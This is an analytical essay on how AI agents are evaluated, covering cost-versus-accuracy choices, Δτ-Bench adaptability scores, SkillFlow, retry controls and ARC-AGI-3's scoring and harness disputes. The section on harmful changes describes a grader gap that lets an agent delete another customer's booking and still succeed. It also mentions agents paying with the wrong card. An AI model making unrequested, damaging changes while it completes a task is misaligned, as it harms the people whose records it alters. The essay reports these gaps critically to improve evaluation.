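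### Putting a price on an error

A buyer who has to choose between points on a chart can replace abstract weights with the cost of a failure. Let c be the cost of an attempt, p the agent's accuracy, and L the average loss from a failed task, such as the staff time needed to put it right. The expected cost per task is

c + (1 − p)L

If a failure costs $15, agent B's expected cost is $2 + 0.30 × $15, or $6.50. The result for each of the three agents depends heavily on L:

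| Loss per failure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4.20 | $2.30 | $0.70 |
| $15 | $7.00 | $6.50 | $7.00 |
| $50 | $14.00 | $17.00 | $22.75 |

B costs $1.75 more per attempt than C and fails on 15 fewer tasks in every 100, so it is the better choice when a failure costs more than $1.75/0.15, or about $11.67. A costs $2 more per attempt than B and fails on 10 fewer tasks in every 100, so it is the best choice when a failure costs more than $2/0.10, or $20. Adding agent D, which costs more and fails more often than the others, doesn't change these thresholds, but it did change the winner under min-max rescaling.

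This calculation also explains HAL's stricter frontier. If leaving a task undone costs as much as failing it, every agent at a corner of the frontier has the lowest expected cost for some value of L. An agent below the frontier is never the best choice, whatever a failure costs.

A simpler measure is cost per success, c/p, which is $5.00 for A, $2.86 for B and $0.45 for C. It ranks C first even if a failure costs $50. This ranking makes sense only if the buyer can recognise failures for free and rerun the agent until it succeeds, with the same chance each time. If a person has to check each attempt at a cost of k, the cost per success becomes (c + k)/p. C is then best if a check costs less than about $6.17, B if it costs between that and $12, and A if it costs more. A developer paid $60 an hour would reach the $6.17 limit after just over six minutes of reading a patch.

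The expected-cost formula treats all failures as equally expensive, but some failures can do much more harm than others. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In HAL's logs of flight-booking runs, some agents paid with the wrong card. A buyer can account for these differences by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by the loss it causes and adding the results. If 1% of an agent's runs end in a $1,000 mistake, those mistakes add $10 to the expected cost of every task, more than any of the three example agents costs to run. But estimating the probability of a rare failure takes far more than 50 tasks.

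The values of c and p must also apply to the buyer's own work. Srinivasan and Menzies found that, on HAL's SWE-bench subset, attempts cost an average of $4.38 for tasks that fewer than 30% of runs solved and $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty. A team with harder problems would therefore pay more per attempt and fail more often. The value of p should also count only acceptable work. In METR's study of coding agents, the test pass rate was well above the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

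### Choosing when the evidence is weak

A more expensive agent may be the better buy even when a test can't confirm that it is more accurate. On the SWE-bench subset, the $170.78 run solved seven more tasks than the $34.16 run, so each additional success cost about $19.52. If the measured gap is accurate, the expensive agent is worth its price whenever a failed repair costs more than that, or about 20 minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour. If the true gap is only a third as large, the threshold rises to about $59. Many software teams lose more than $59 on a failed repair, so the expensive agent might well be the better choice for them. A team whose failures cost around $30 has more reason to test both agents on additional tasks.

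Srinivasan and Menzies examined how a buyer could spend less on testing agents. In successive halving, the buyer spends a little on every candidate, drops the lower-scoring half, spends more on the rest, and repeats. In a replay of HAL's SWE-bench records, this method needed about $354 to make an acceptable choice 80% of the time, while running all 34 candidates on all 48 tasks cost $5,400. The standard was lenient, because any affordable agent counted as acceptable if the results did not clearly separate it from the best affordable one. With a quarter of the full testing budget, the method picked the top-scoring affordable agent about 60% of the time, although its choices were only 1.4 points less accurate on average. The replay also assumed that the buyer knew each task's cost in advance. Under that assumption, successive halving was the cheapest method or tied for cheapest on all seven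 benchmarks, but when the costs were unknown, it was cheapest on only four.

A chart of accuracy against cost lets buyers decide for themselves how much extra accuracy is worth, but they still have to estimate the cost of a failure and judge whether the differences on the chart are real. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for testing changes to coding agents, also reports score and cost together and leaves the decision to the user.

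A two-axis chart also leaves out anything the evaluator didn't measure or the designer didn't plot. Time is fairly easy to add if the buyer can put a price on waiting. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of longer desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra at high effort cost $7.39 per task and took about 15 minutes, while Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort cost $2.91 and took 34 minutes. If someone has to wait for the result and their time is worth more than about $14 an hour, Astra is cheaper overall, even before counting its higher score (75.0% versus 59.9%). For work that runs overnight, the delay may cost nothing.

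Adaptability is harder to price because it can change p itself. Suppose the adaptability figures in the three-agent example are ratios of accuracy after a change in conditions to accuracy before it. A's accuracy would then fall from 80% to 24%, and B's from 70% to 42%. If more than about 36% of tasks came under the new conditions, A would solve fewer tasks than B overall while costing twice as much, so no value of L would justify choosing A.

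## Measuring adaptability when an agent's tools change

An agent that books artists for events may have learned to check an artist's calendar with one tool and create the booking with another. If the company replaces both tools with a single new one, the old procedure stops working, even though customers still ask for the same thing. *Δτ-Bench* (Delta-tau-Bench), which Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) released in October, measures how well agents cope with such changes.

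### Six versions of the same tools

The benchmark has 1,588 tasks in 42 areas of work, including artist booking, farm equipment and clinical procedures. It sets aside 397 of them for testing. As in τ²-bench, the agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools that read or change a database. Each task's request and required result stay the same across six versions of the tools.

A language model writes the tool changes between versions. It may rename a tool, alter its inputs, split it into several tools, or merge several tools into one. The old tool may be removed or stay available beside its replacement. The second version removed 161 of the 892 tools, changed 176 others and added 110 new ones. Some tool descriptions are deliberately incomplete or out of date.

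Automatic checks reject any version of the tools that can't do everything the original tools could. This keeps every task solvable, but it also excludes a common kind of change. A real supplier may withdraw a function, and the agent should then tell the customer that it can't help.

### Four scores from the same runs

For each task and version, the benchmark's designers compute a reference path, the shortest sequence of tool calls that their search finds. They also compute a cheapest path, using a cost from 1 to 10 that a language model assigned to each tool. Let S be 1 if the agent succeeds at a task and 0 if it fails, W the length of the reference path, and Ŵ the number of calls the agent made. The credit for one task is

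credit = S × min(W/Ŵ, 1)

Over all tasks, the success rate is the average of S, and path efficiency is the average credit. The Improvement Discovery Rate (IDR) is the average credit over tasks whose reference path became shorter since the previous version. The Degradation Adaptation Rate (DAR) is the average credit over tasks whose reference path became longer.

An invented example with four tasks shows how the scores differ:

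| Task | Reference path before | Reference path now | Agent's calls | Outcome | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book an artist | 4 | 2 | 4 | Success | 0.50 |
| Move a booking | 4 | 2 | 2 | Success | 1.00 |
| Renew a contract | 3 | 5 | 10 | Success | 0.50 |
| Record a payment | 3 | 3 | 6 | Failure | 0 |

The success rate is 75% and path efficiency is 50%. The IDR is 75%, the average of the first two credits, and the DAR is 50%, based only on the contract task.

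In the first task, the agent used the old four-call route, which still worked, and ignored the new two-call route. It discovered nothing but still got half credit towards its Improvement Discovery Rate. If the route had shortened only from five calls to four, the agent would have scored 0.80 for ignoring the improvement.

Neither IDR nor DAR compares an agent's performance before and after its tools change. An agent with a DAR of 30% may have fallen from 60% on those tasks, or it may have scored 30% all along. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks has nothing to unlearn, because it sees only the current tools. Its IDR and DAR are its path efficiency on two selected groups of tasks.

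### Harmful changes that still count as success

A task counts as a success if the agent's changes to the database include all the required ones. The published formula has no penalty for extra changes, so an agent that makes the booking a customer asked for but also deletes somebody else's still succeeds. A harmful change causes a failure only if it undoes or overwrites a required one.

τ²-bench's own grader would fail that run, because it compares the final database with an answer key. In Δτ-Bench, the deletion can lower path efficiency, since it takes an extra call. On a task with a two-call reference path, one extra call cuts the credit from 1 to 0.67, but a harmless lookup would cost just as much.

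This weakness is more serious when tools change. An agent trying out unfamiliar tools, or using a merged tool that does more than the agent needs, is probably more likely to alter something by accident. A company using the benchmark to choose an agent would benefit from also checking the final databases for unrequested changes.

### What happened to the early gains

Qiao and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and harness. The best solved 42.3% of the tasks. These five show how success and efficiency can diverge:

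| Agent | Success | Path efficiency | Average credit per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness | 42.3% | 26.9% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.7% | 25.5% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.3% | 13.5% | 0.41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3% | 19.4% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 23.1% | 0.73 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved slightly more tasks than GLM-5.2 but took much longer routes. GPT-5.5 without Codex solved the fewest tasks of the five but took the most direct routes when it succeeded.

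Changed tools explain only some of the failures. In a separate test with an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, success rose when the researchers gave the agent only the relevant current tools. It did not rise further when they also supplied the reference path, which gives the order in which to call those tools. The failures that remained are therefore weak evidence about the agent's adaptability.

The team also tested four methods for learning skills, which are written procedures that an agent saves and consults on later tasks. AutoSkill extracts them from users' requests, Trace2Skill from successful and failed runs, and EvoSkill mainly from failures. SkillOpt repeatedly edits a skill document and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on held-out tasks. All four used DeepSeek-V3.2.

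With the first version of the tools, every method beat the same agent without skills, but AutoSkill had a lower success rate than that agent with the third and fifth versions. SkillOpt had the highest success rate of the four with every version, but it didn't consistently lead on IDR or DAR. It also used about 3 million tokens per task to write and revise its skills, two to three times as many as the others.

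The most dramatic result is probably the least reliable. In the third version, the DAR of both AutoSkill and EvoSkill fell to zero, while the agent without skills scored 11.11%. One efficient success in nine tasks would give 11.11%, so if the group was that small, a single task could account for the whole difference.

To keep the skills current, the researchers built STEWARD, which revises the affected skills after each change and supplies skills and tools together. It averaged a 39.0% success rate, compared with 36.4% for SkillOpt, and also did better on IDR and DAR.

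A comparison of three ways to maintain STEWARD's skills shows that the DAR depends little on learning. With DeepSeek-V3.2, regular updates gave a DAR of 26.5%, rebuilding the whole collection each time gave 24.2%, and leaving the skills unchanged after the first version gave 24.3%. Frozen skills can't adapt, so most of the score must come from other sources, such as the model's general competence with tools or its ability to find replacements during a task.

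### Learning from related tasks

Δτ-Bench changes the tools and keeps the tasks. *SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name, which instead gives the agent a series of different tasks that share a workflow. The benchmark has 166 tasks in 20 families of eight or nine. The tasks in one family, for example, involve updating monthly financial workbooks.

The model starts each family of tasks without skills and works from the easiest task to the hardest. After each task, it receives a record of its attempt and a description of what was wrong or missing, and it can add, revise or delete skills before the next one. Because the tasks get harder, a falling success rate within a family doesn't show that learning has failed. The researchers therefore compare each model's results with its results without skills.

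| Model | Without skills | With skills | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% | 71.1% | +8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 52.4% | 46.4% | −6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3% | 34.9% | +6.6 |

Of the 11 models tested, MiniMax M2.5 had the second-largest gain but only the tenth-highest final score. GPT-5.3 Codex consulted stored skills on 85% of tasks, more than any other model, and had the largest loss. An agent may save a faulty procedure and repeat the mistake on later tasks.

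When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the full history of its earlier work instead of skills, it solved only 51.0% of the tasks, so more text alone doesn't explain its improvement.

The gains are still uncertain, because even the largest is only 14 tasks. If the correlation between a model's results with and without skills is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's gain runs from about 1 to 16 points, and the interval for MiniMax M2.5 just includes zero. Both intervals would be wider if results within a task family are positively correlated.

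### When a second attempt succeeds by luck

SkillFlow always moves the agent on to a new task. Other studies let an agent learn from a failure and then try the same task again, which makes luck easy to mistake for learning. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each task in one half of a test and no chance of solving the rest. It will solve about 30% of the tasks on the first attempt and about 49% within four attempts, even if it learns nothing.

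*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect directly. An agent worked on 87 command-line tasks. After each failure, a second agent, which didn't see the tests, read the record of the attempt and revised the first agent's memory. The control agent had the same number of attempts, but its memory didn't change. Both conditions used the same first attempt.

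| Condition | Attempts allowed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 1 | 30 |
| Agent with the starting memory | 1 | 28 |
| Starting memory, plain retries | 4 | 51 |
| Memory revised after each failure | 4 | 53 |

Adaptation seems to solve 23 more tasks than the plain agent's single attempt, but it solves only two more than plain retries. It solved seven tasks that the retries missed and failed on five that they solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77).

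Adaptation may still have helped a little. On the 56 tasks for which the agent had learned a skill, success per attempt rose from 17.4% to 21.9%, though the confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.9 to 9.8 points. On one task the team studied closely, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with the revised memory and 7 of 16 with the starting memory. The benefit may be concentrated in a few tasks.

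No standard allowance for luck can be subtracted from every result, because the gain from retrying varies. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports success both on the first attempt and within four attempts. On a test of long conversations, GPT-5.2 without memory scored 52.8% on the first attempt and 70.1% within four. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without memory scored 48.2% on both measures. A study therefore needs its own retry control for each model and set of tasks.

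The number of attempts allowed can also change which method ranks first. On the conversation test, a method called Reflexion, in which the agent reviews its failure before trying again, reached 98.2% within four attempts. But it carries nothing over to the next task, so its first-attempt score is still 52.8%. One version of the researchers' own method does carry experience over, and it scored 67.4% on the first attempt and 97.1% within four. That version would suit a company that gets only one chance with each customer, while Reflexion did slightly better for cases where failed attempts do little harm. Reflexion also did far better than plain retries on this test, so feedback can clearly help. How much of this improvement counts as learning depends on how much the feedback reveals about the answer.

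A cleaner test gives the agent new tasks and allows the same number of attempts with and without learning. Yu, Wu and colleagues also ran this test on retail tasks from τ²-bench, building memories from failures on 16 tasks and testing them on 86 others. Every memory that the agent consulted on the new tasks raised success by 9 to 17 points. This is much better evidence of learning than the retry experiment, although it comes from a single preprint and covers one kind of work.

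### Level, gain, retention and recovery

Even if chance doesn't affect the scores, which agent is most adaptable depends on how adaptability is defined. Suppose agent E solves 70% of 100 test tasks before its tools change and 65% after it has had time to adjust, while agent F goes from 40% to 50%. E is more adaptable if we judge by the score after the change, but F is if we judge by improvement.

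Two more measures need more detail than those four percentages. Retention is the share of previously solved tasks that an agent still solves. Suppose E still solves 60 of its original 70 and F still solves 30 of its original 40. Speed of recovery requires repeated tests as the agent gains experience with the new tools:

| Agent | Before the change | Immediately after | After 50 practice tasks | After 100 practice tasks |
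|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 70% | 45% | 60% | 65% |
| F | 40% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The measures then give different winners:

| Measure | E | F | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final level | 65% | 50% | E |
| Gain | −5 points | +10 points | F |
| Retention | 86% | 75% | E |
| Practice tasks needed to regain its own former level | More than 100 | 50 | F |
| Practice tasks needed to reach 60% | 50 | More than 100 | E |

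A company choosing between these agents for the new tools should usually pick E. If success rates change steadily between the tests, E solves about 57 of the first 100 tasks after the change and F solves about 40, so F fails more customer requests even though it improves more.

Gain is more useful than level for comparing learning methods on the same starting agent. Between different agents, it favours those with more room to improve, since an agent that starts at 95% can gain at most five points. Gain is also harder to measure than level, because it combines the errors of two scores. E leads F by 15 points on final level but trails by 15 points on gain. If the errors in all four scores are independent, the interval for the difference is about 1 to 29 points for level and about −4 to 34 for gain. The 100 tasks are therefore enough to distinguish the agents by level but not by gain. Comparing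 results task by task would narrow both intervals.

Retention matters to a company that still receives its old kinds of request, but measuring it also requires a control. In their retail experiments, Yu, Wu and colleagues looked at 42 tasks that the agent had solved on every attempt. After accepted updates to its memory, the agent no longer had a perfect record on four of them (9.5%). But when they reran the agent with an unchanged memory, it lost its perfect record on 25.9% of the tasks, so the four losses are not good evidence of forgetting.

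Recovery speed is most useful where tools change often. An agent that needs 100 tasks to recover will not finish recovering if the tools change again after 50. Reports of recovery speed have to state the target, because the ranking of E and F reverses when the target changes from each agent's own former level to a fixed 60%.

### What would show that these measures capture one trait

To test whether adaptability is a single trait, researchers could run the same large group of agents through several benchmarks with different kinds of change and calculate each agent's final level, gain, retention and recovery speed on each benchmark. If it is a single trait, the agents' rankings should agree across measures and benchmarks (convergent validity), and should agree less with rankings by ordinary accuracy than with each other (discriminant validity). Ideally, the scores would also predict how well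 agents handle a change that none of the benchmarks included.

Any agreement between the scores would come partly from their formulas. All four Δτ-Bench scores count success, so an agent that solves more tasks will tend to score higher on each. STEWARD's better results on all of them are therefore weak evidence that the scores measure a single trait. The final level also overlaps with the gain, since it is the starting level plus the gain.

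Despite that overlap, the rank correlation between final level and gain in the published SkillFlow figures is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance with 11 models. SkillOpt's results on Δτ-Bench also fit poorly with a single trait, since it led in success but not consistently in IDR or DAR. This evidence is too weak to rule out a common trait, but neither benchmark gives a buyer good reason to substitute one adaptability score for another.

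## ARC-AGI-3 and its single score for adaptive efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The agent must work out each game's rules and goal by playing. Its score combines how many levels it finishes with how few moves it needs.

### Games without instructions

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. The game waits for each move. An agent might discover that one key moves a small block to the right, that walls stop the block, and that the level ends when the block reaches a door that the agent has unlocked. Later levels combine such rules with new ones.

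The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions like green for "go", so players can rely only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide. Every game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy tutorial. Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private, using half to test commercial models (the semi-private set) and half for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly follow different rules, so practice on the public ones should help less.

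ARC-AGI-3 follows a 2019 proposal by François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, to judge general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how well it performs skills it already has. A program's skill at Go after millions of games doesn't show how quickly it would learn another game. A test based on Chollet's idea therefore needs unfamiliar tasks and some measure of the resources used to learn them.

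That measure could be time, data, computing power or exposure to risk. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that describes the benchmark, uses the number of actions a player takes to finish a game it has never seen, including exploratory moves, as a proxy for all of these.

### From a count of moves to a percentage

The formula is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). It starts with a human baseline for each level. ARC Prize had about ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by their number of actions and takes the upper median, which is the third-best of four or five finishers. If h is that person's number of actions and a is the agent's, then

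level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent that matches the baseline scores 1. Taking twice as many actions gives 0.25, and an unfinished level gives 0.

The paper's text correctly gives a maximum level score of 115%, as does ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, but the printed equation is wrong. The equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.15², or about 1.32. The best evidence is in *OPINE-World* (2026), which presents an agent for these games. Its scorer applies the cap after squaring, and it reproduced 1,296 level scores from public scorecards, using the cap in force for each card.

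The scorer then takes a weighted average of the level scores, with each level's number as its weight. It also limits the game score to the share of the total weight that belongs to finished levels:

game score = min(weight of finished levels / total weight, sum of weight × level score / total weight)

The benchmark score is the average over all games. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5, or 15. Four invented agents show what the formula rewards:

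| Agent | What it does | Calculation | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3, fails 4 and 5 | 6/15 | 40% |
| H | Finishes all five with twice the baseline actions | 0.25 × 15/15 | 25% |
| J | Uses 10% fewer actions on levels 1 to 4 and 19% more on level 5 | (1.15 × 10 + 0.706 × 5)/15 | 100% |
| K | Uses 10% fewer actions on levels 1 to 4, fails level 5 | 1.15 × 10/15 is 77%, above the limit of 10/15 | 67% |

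J's bonus on four levels makes up for a slow fifth level. K earns the same bonus but gains nothing from it, because K left a level unfinished and extra efficiency can never make up for that. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that borrows the formula, also notes this limit.

J's result conflicts with ARC Prize's own explanation of a perfect score. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says 100% means that an AI system matched or beat the median human's efficiency on every level, but J fell short on the hardest one. How far an agent can fall short and still score 100% depends on where the cap is applied. Under the real rule, an agent with the full bonus on the first four levels can take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth, compared with 68% more under the printed equation.

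### Testing the reasons for the square

ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions to penalise brute force and to separate agents close to human efficiency from much less efficient ones. Without the square, an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person would get half the credit, which the designers considered too generous.

ARC Prize had some reason to worry about brute force. In a 2025 preview competition, the top two entries tried as many actions as they could to find winning combinations, although both used some information to guide the search. The winner scored 12.58%. According to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart*, ARC Prize added the square in March 2026, shortly before the full release.

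On a single level, squaring preserves the order of two agents' scores but changes the gap between them. With a baseline of 10 actions, agents that take 11 and 12 actions are 8 percentage points apart without squaring and 13 points apart with it. Agents that take 40 and 50 actions are 5 points apart without squaring and about 2 points apart with it. The designers' argument therefore holds for agents at least half as efficient as people. For weaker agents, including all the models ARC Prize tested at launch, squaring makes progress harder to see.

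Over several levels, squaring can also change the ranking. H would score 50% and beat G without squaring, but with it, H beats G only if it needs less than about 1.58 times the baseline. A company that wants finished work would probably prefer H, which is slow but completes every level. ARC Prize says the formula always rewards finishing more levels. This is true for a single agent, which never loses points by completing another level, but an agent that completes more levels can still score lower than one that completes fewer.

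Real agents can also score well below the percentage of levels they complete. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), which presents another agent for the games, cites a Symbolica system that completed 113 of the 182 public levels (62%) but scored 36%. The weights account for part of the gap, because agents tend to fail the later levels, which count more.

Official tests also limit brute force by stopping an agent once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, a rule ARC Prize adopted to save money. The slowest possible success scores 4%, so official tests can't produce ARC Prize's frequent example of an agent that takes 100 actions to a person's 10 and scores 1%. The designers consider the effect negligible because slower successes would score so little anyway, but the limit can also deny an agent credit for later levels, since it has to finish one level to reach the next. An agent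 that needs six times the baseline to understand level 2, and would then have played well, loses the credit for every later level.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans because at least two people finished each of them, but a typical person might not finish or score 100%. ARC Prize's published records cover 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which only 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game completed it, while only two of 14 completed another. The baseline leaves out anyone who failed the level, so it reflects a typical successful player.

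In *momom2's shortform*, a forum writer compared the claim about human and AI performance to p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result). The writer argued that the metric penalizes performance below human level and doesn't show performance above it, which makes it close to a yes-or-no test.

The complaint about the ceiling is fair, because an agent gets the full bonus for using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline and no extra credit for doing better. In the public game m0r0, the *OPINE-World* agent finished in 259 actions, compared with a human reference of 1,107. If the savings were spread evenly over the levels, an agent that needed about 1,030 actions would have received the same score. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness for the games, reports total actions as well as RHAE to distinguish runs with equal scores. Witness reports the usual score, an uncapped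 version, and another version that uses the fewest possible steps as the reference instead of a human's.

The description of the benchmark as a yes-or-no test is now less accurate. Later models have scored 30%, 39% and 63%, so the metric registers partial success.

### The April revision and the change of leader

At launch, the baseline was the second-best result among ten people, and an AI could score at most 100% on any level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median result and raised the cap to 115%.

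ARC Prize gave two reasons for changing the scoring. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the best possible number of moves, so a baseline from a very good run partly rewarded luck. And a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. ARC Prize added the limit on the game score at the same time, because otherwise an agent could have used the new bonus to make up for levels it never finished.

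The published ranking of the models changed as well:

| Model | March version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0.10% |

The new formula alone probably did not put Opus 4.6 in first place. An easier baseline and a higher cap should raise an agent's score or leave it unchanged, but GPT-5.4's score fell. Other possible causes include changes to the games, the human data or the runs themselves. *OPINE-World* compared scorecards and found that ARC Prize released new versions of 15 public games as part of the April update. The April version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists one score per model, with no margin of error and no explanation of the difference, so the cause remains unknown.

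In April, Opus 4.6 led Gemini by only about the value of one tutorial level. In a six-level game, finishing only the tutorial at human efficiency earns 1/21 of the game score, which adds about 0.09 points over the 55 games in the semi-private set. The designers accept that even an agent that moves at random may occasionally finish a tutorial level.

### Thinking costs nothing

Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count as actions, and neither tokens nor money affects the score. An agent can therefore take fewer actions by thinking more. The *OPINE-World* agent writes a program that imitates the game, checks it against what it has seen, and searches for a solution inside the program, where moves don't count as actions. Over its benchmark runs, the agent spent 174 hours writing and revising these programs.

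Whether this is a flaw depends on the work. If a robot could break something with every wrong move, its evaluator should reward planning that avoids mistakes. An extra action hardly matters when an agent is sorting documents, but hours of computing could make the job too expensive to be worth doing.

The designers argue that the number of actions is a reasonable stand-in for the other resources, and results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra partly support this. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model generally cost less in total when it reasoned more, because it needed fewer moves. ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses:

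| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

But the number of moves tracks cost only within one model, not between a model and people. Astra matched people in moves, yet its best run cost about $342 per game, roughly 20 times the estimated $17 for a game solved by a person. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved, and a successful attempt took a median of 8.1 minutes. The $17 estimate is based on these figures and excludes failed attempts.

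### Whether to test the model or the harness

When ARC Prize released the benchmark, it excluded harnesses from its official leaderboard. Every model received the same short prompt and no tools, although ARC Prize could not see whether a model used tools behind the supplier's interface. The foundation argued that a harness built for these games contains the intelligence of the people who built it, and that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need such help.

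ARC Prize keeps scores on public games off its official leaderboard and lists them separately, with a warning against treating them as progress towards general intelligence. Its own tests gave it good reason to do this. Researchers built harnesses using three public games and then tried them on the rest. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

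Harnesses have since produced high scores on the public games. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% alone, but the *OPINE-World* agent, which uses the same model, scored 78.4%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the agent Tycho at 100% for $2,986. *Kepler* (2026) reports perfect scores in 48 of 50 results, from two models on 25 games each. Developers could study these games beforehand, so the scores are weak evidence of how the same harnesses would do on unfamiliar ones.

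Even on public games, small differences in the testing software can affect the score. The score for an earlier set of *Kepler* runs fell to 94.42% when ARC Prize's server replayed them. In two of the runs, the agent had clicked outside the grid. The developers' local software accepted those clicks, but the server rejected them.

The dispute over harnesses also affects comparisons between the companies' models. ARC Prize reported 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI's own run of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, which would put it ahead. These figures may not cover the same games, because *OPINE-World* reproduces the 7.8% from records of the 25 public games, while the Opus 5 score comes from the semi-private set. A fair comparison would also need to give both models equivalent memory and tools.

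By September, ARC Prize was publishing results with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. This is close to the original arrangement, in which the model could see its whole reply on the next turn. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes.

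ARC Prize treats the Standard result, which is 62.7% for Astra, as the one for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI's launch announcement claims that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, but this is true only of the results with the Provider Adapter. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. When the setting was the same, changing the harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Both differences are larger than the 32.5 points between Astra's Standard score and the score ARC Prize reported for Opus 5.

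OpenAI has a reasonable case for counting the higher score. The Provider Adapter's features are general and contain no strategies for these games, so ARC Prize's original objection to specially built harnesses doesn't apply. A customer who uses Astra with those features also benefits from them. ARC Prize itself had predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up in the companies' products. But the 99.9% can't fairly be ranked against a rival model's score unless the rival also had its own supplier's memory features. For someone choosing between two products, the most useful comparison would test each model with the best general features its supplier offers and report the cost.

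### Evidence about useful work

There is some evidence that the score reflects skill at exploration and modelling, which the designers say the games test. *Workspace Optimization* cites an analysis of 160 runs in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 noticed what individual actions did but did not combine these observations into a correct theory of the game. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory, and GPT-5.5 often formed no theory at all. ARC Prize found that Astra, which scored far higher, expressed each game's rules in logical form and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. However, ARC Prize already knew how well Astra had done when it examined the model's reasoning.

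There is much less evidence about useful work. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper credits the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks with signalling the arrival of reasoning models and coding agents. That observation was made afterwards and concerns two broad advances, so it doesn't show that an agent with a higher score does better work. The paper doesn't compare RHAE with any measure of job performance. A panel of three professors reviews ARC Prize's scoring and testing methods, but their approval would not show that the scores predict anything outside the games.

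The games also differ from most jobs. They exclude language and specialised knowledge, both of which an agent needs to repair software or answer customers. They don't explain the goal or supply instructions, whereas an employer normally does both. The closest real task is probably operating unfamiliar software without a manual, where wrong clicks could do damage.

One comparison suggests that a large gap in RHAE can disappear in ordinary office work. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's Standard score was about twice Claude Opus 5's, but the two models tied at 91.6%, with similar times and costs, on the OSWorld desktop tasks that Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues used to measure speed. They may have tied partly because the desktop tasks had become easy for both, and two models are far too few to establish a pattern.

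ARC Prize describes better harnesses as economically valuable even when they don't represent progress towards general intelligence, and it doesn't claim that its official score measures economic value. A company that plans to run its agents in a harness therefore has little reason to rely on a score for which ARC Prize deliberately limits what the harness can do.

A better test would check, across a few dozen agents, whether RHAE scores predict how well the agents handle unfamiliar tools at work, such as the changed tools in Δτ-Bench. It would also have to check whether RHAE predicts this better than ordinary accuracy does, since capable models tend to do well on both. The test would need the Standard harness or harder games, because all four of Astra's listed results with the Provider Adapter fall between 98.4% and 99.9%, which leaves almost no variation to compare with other results.

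## Self-improving agents selected by benchmark score

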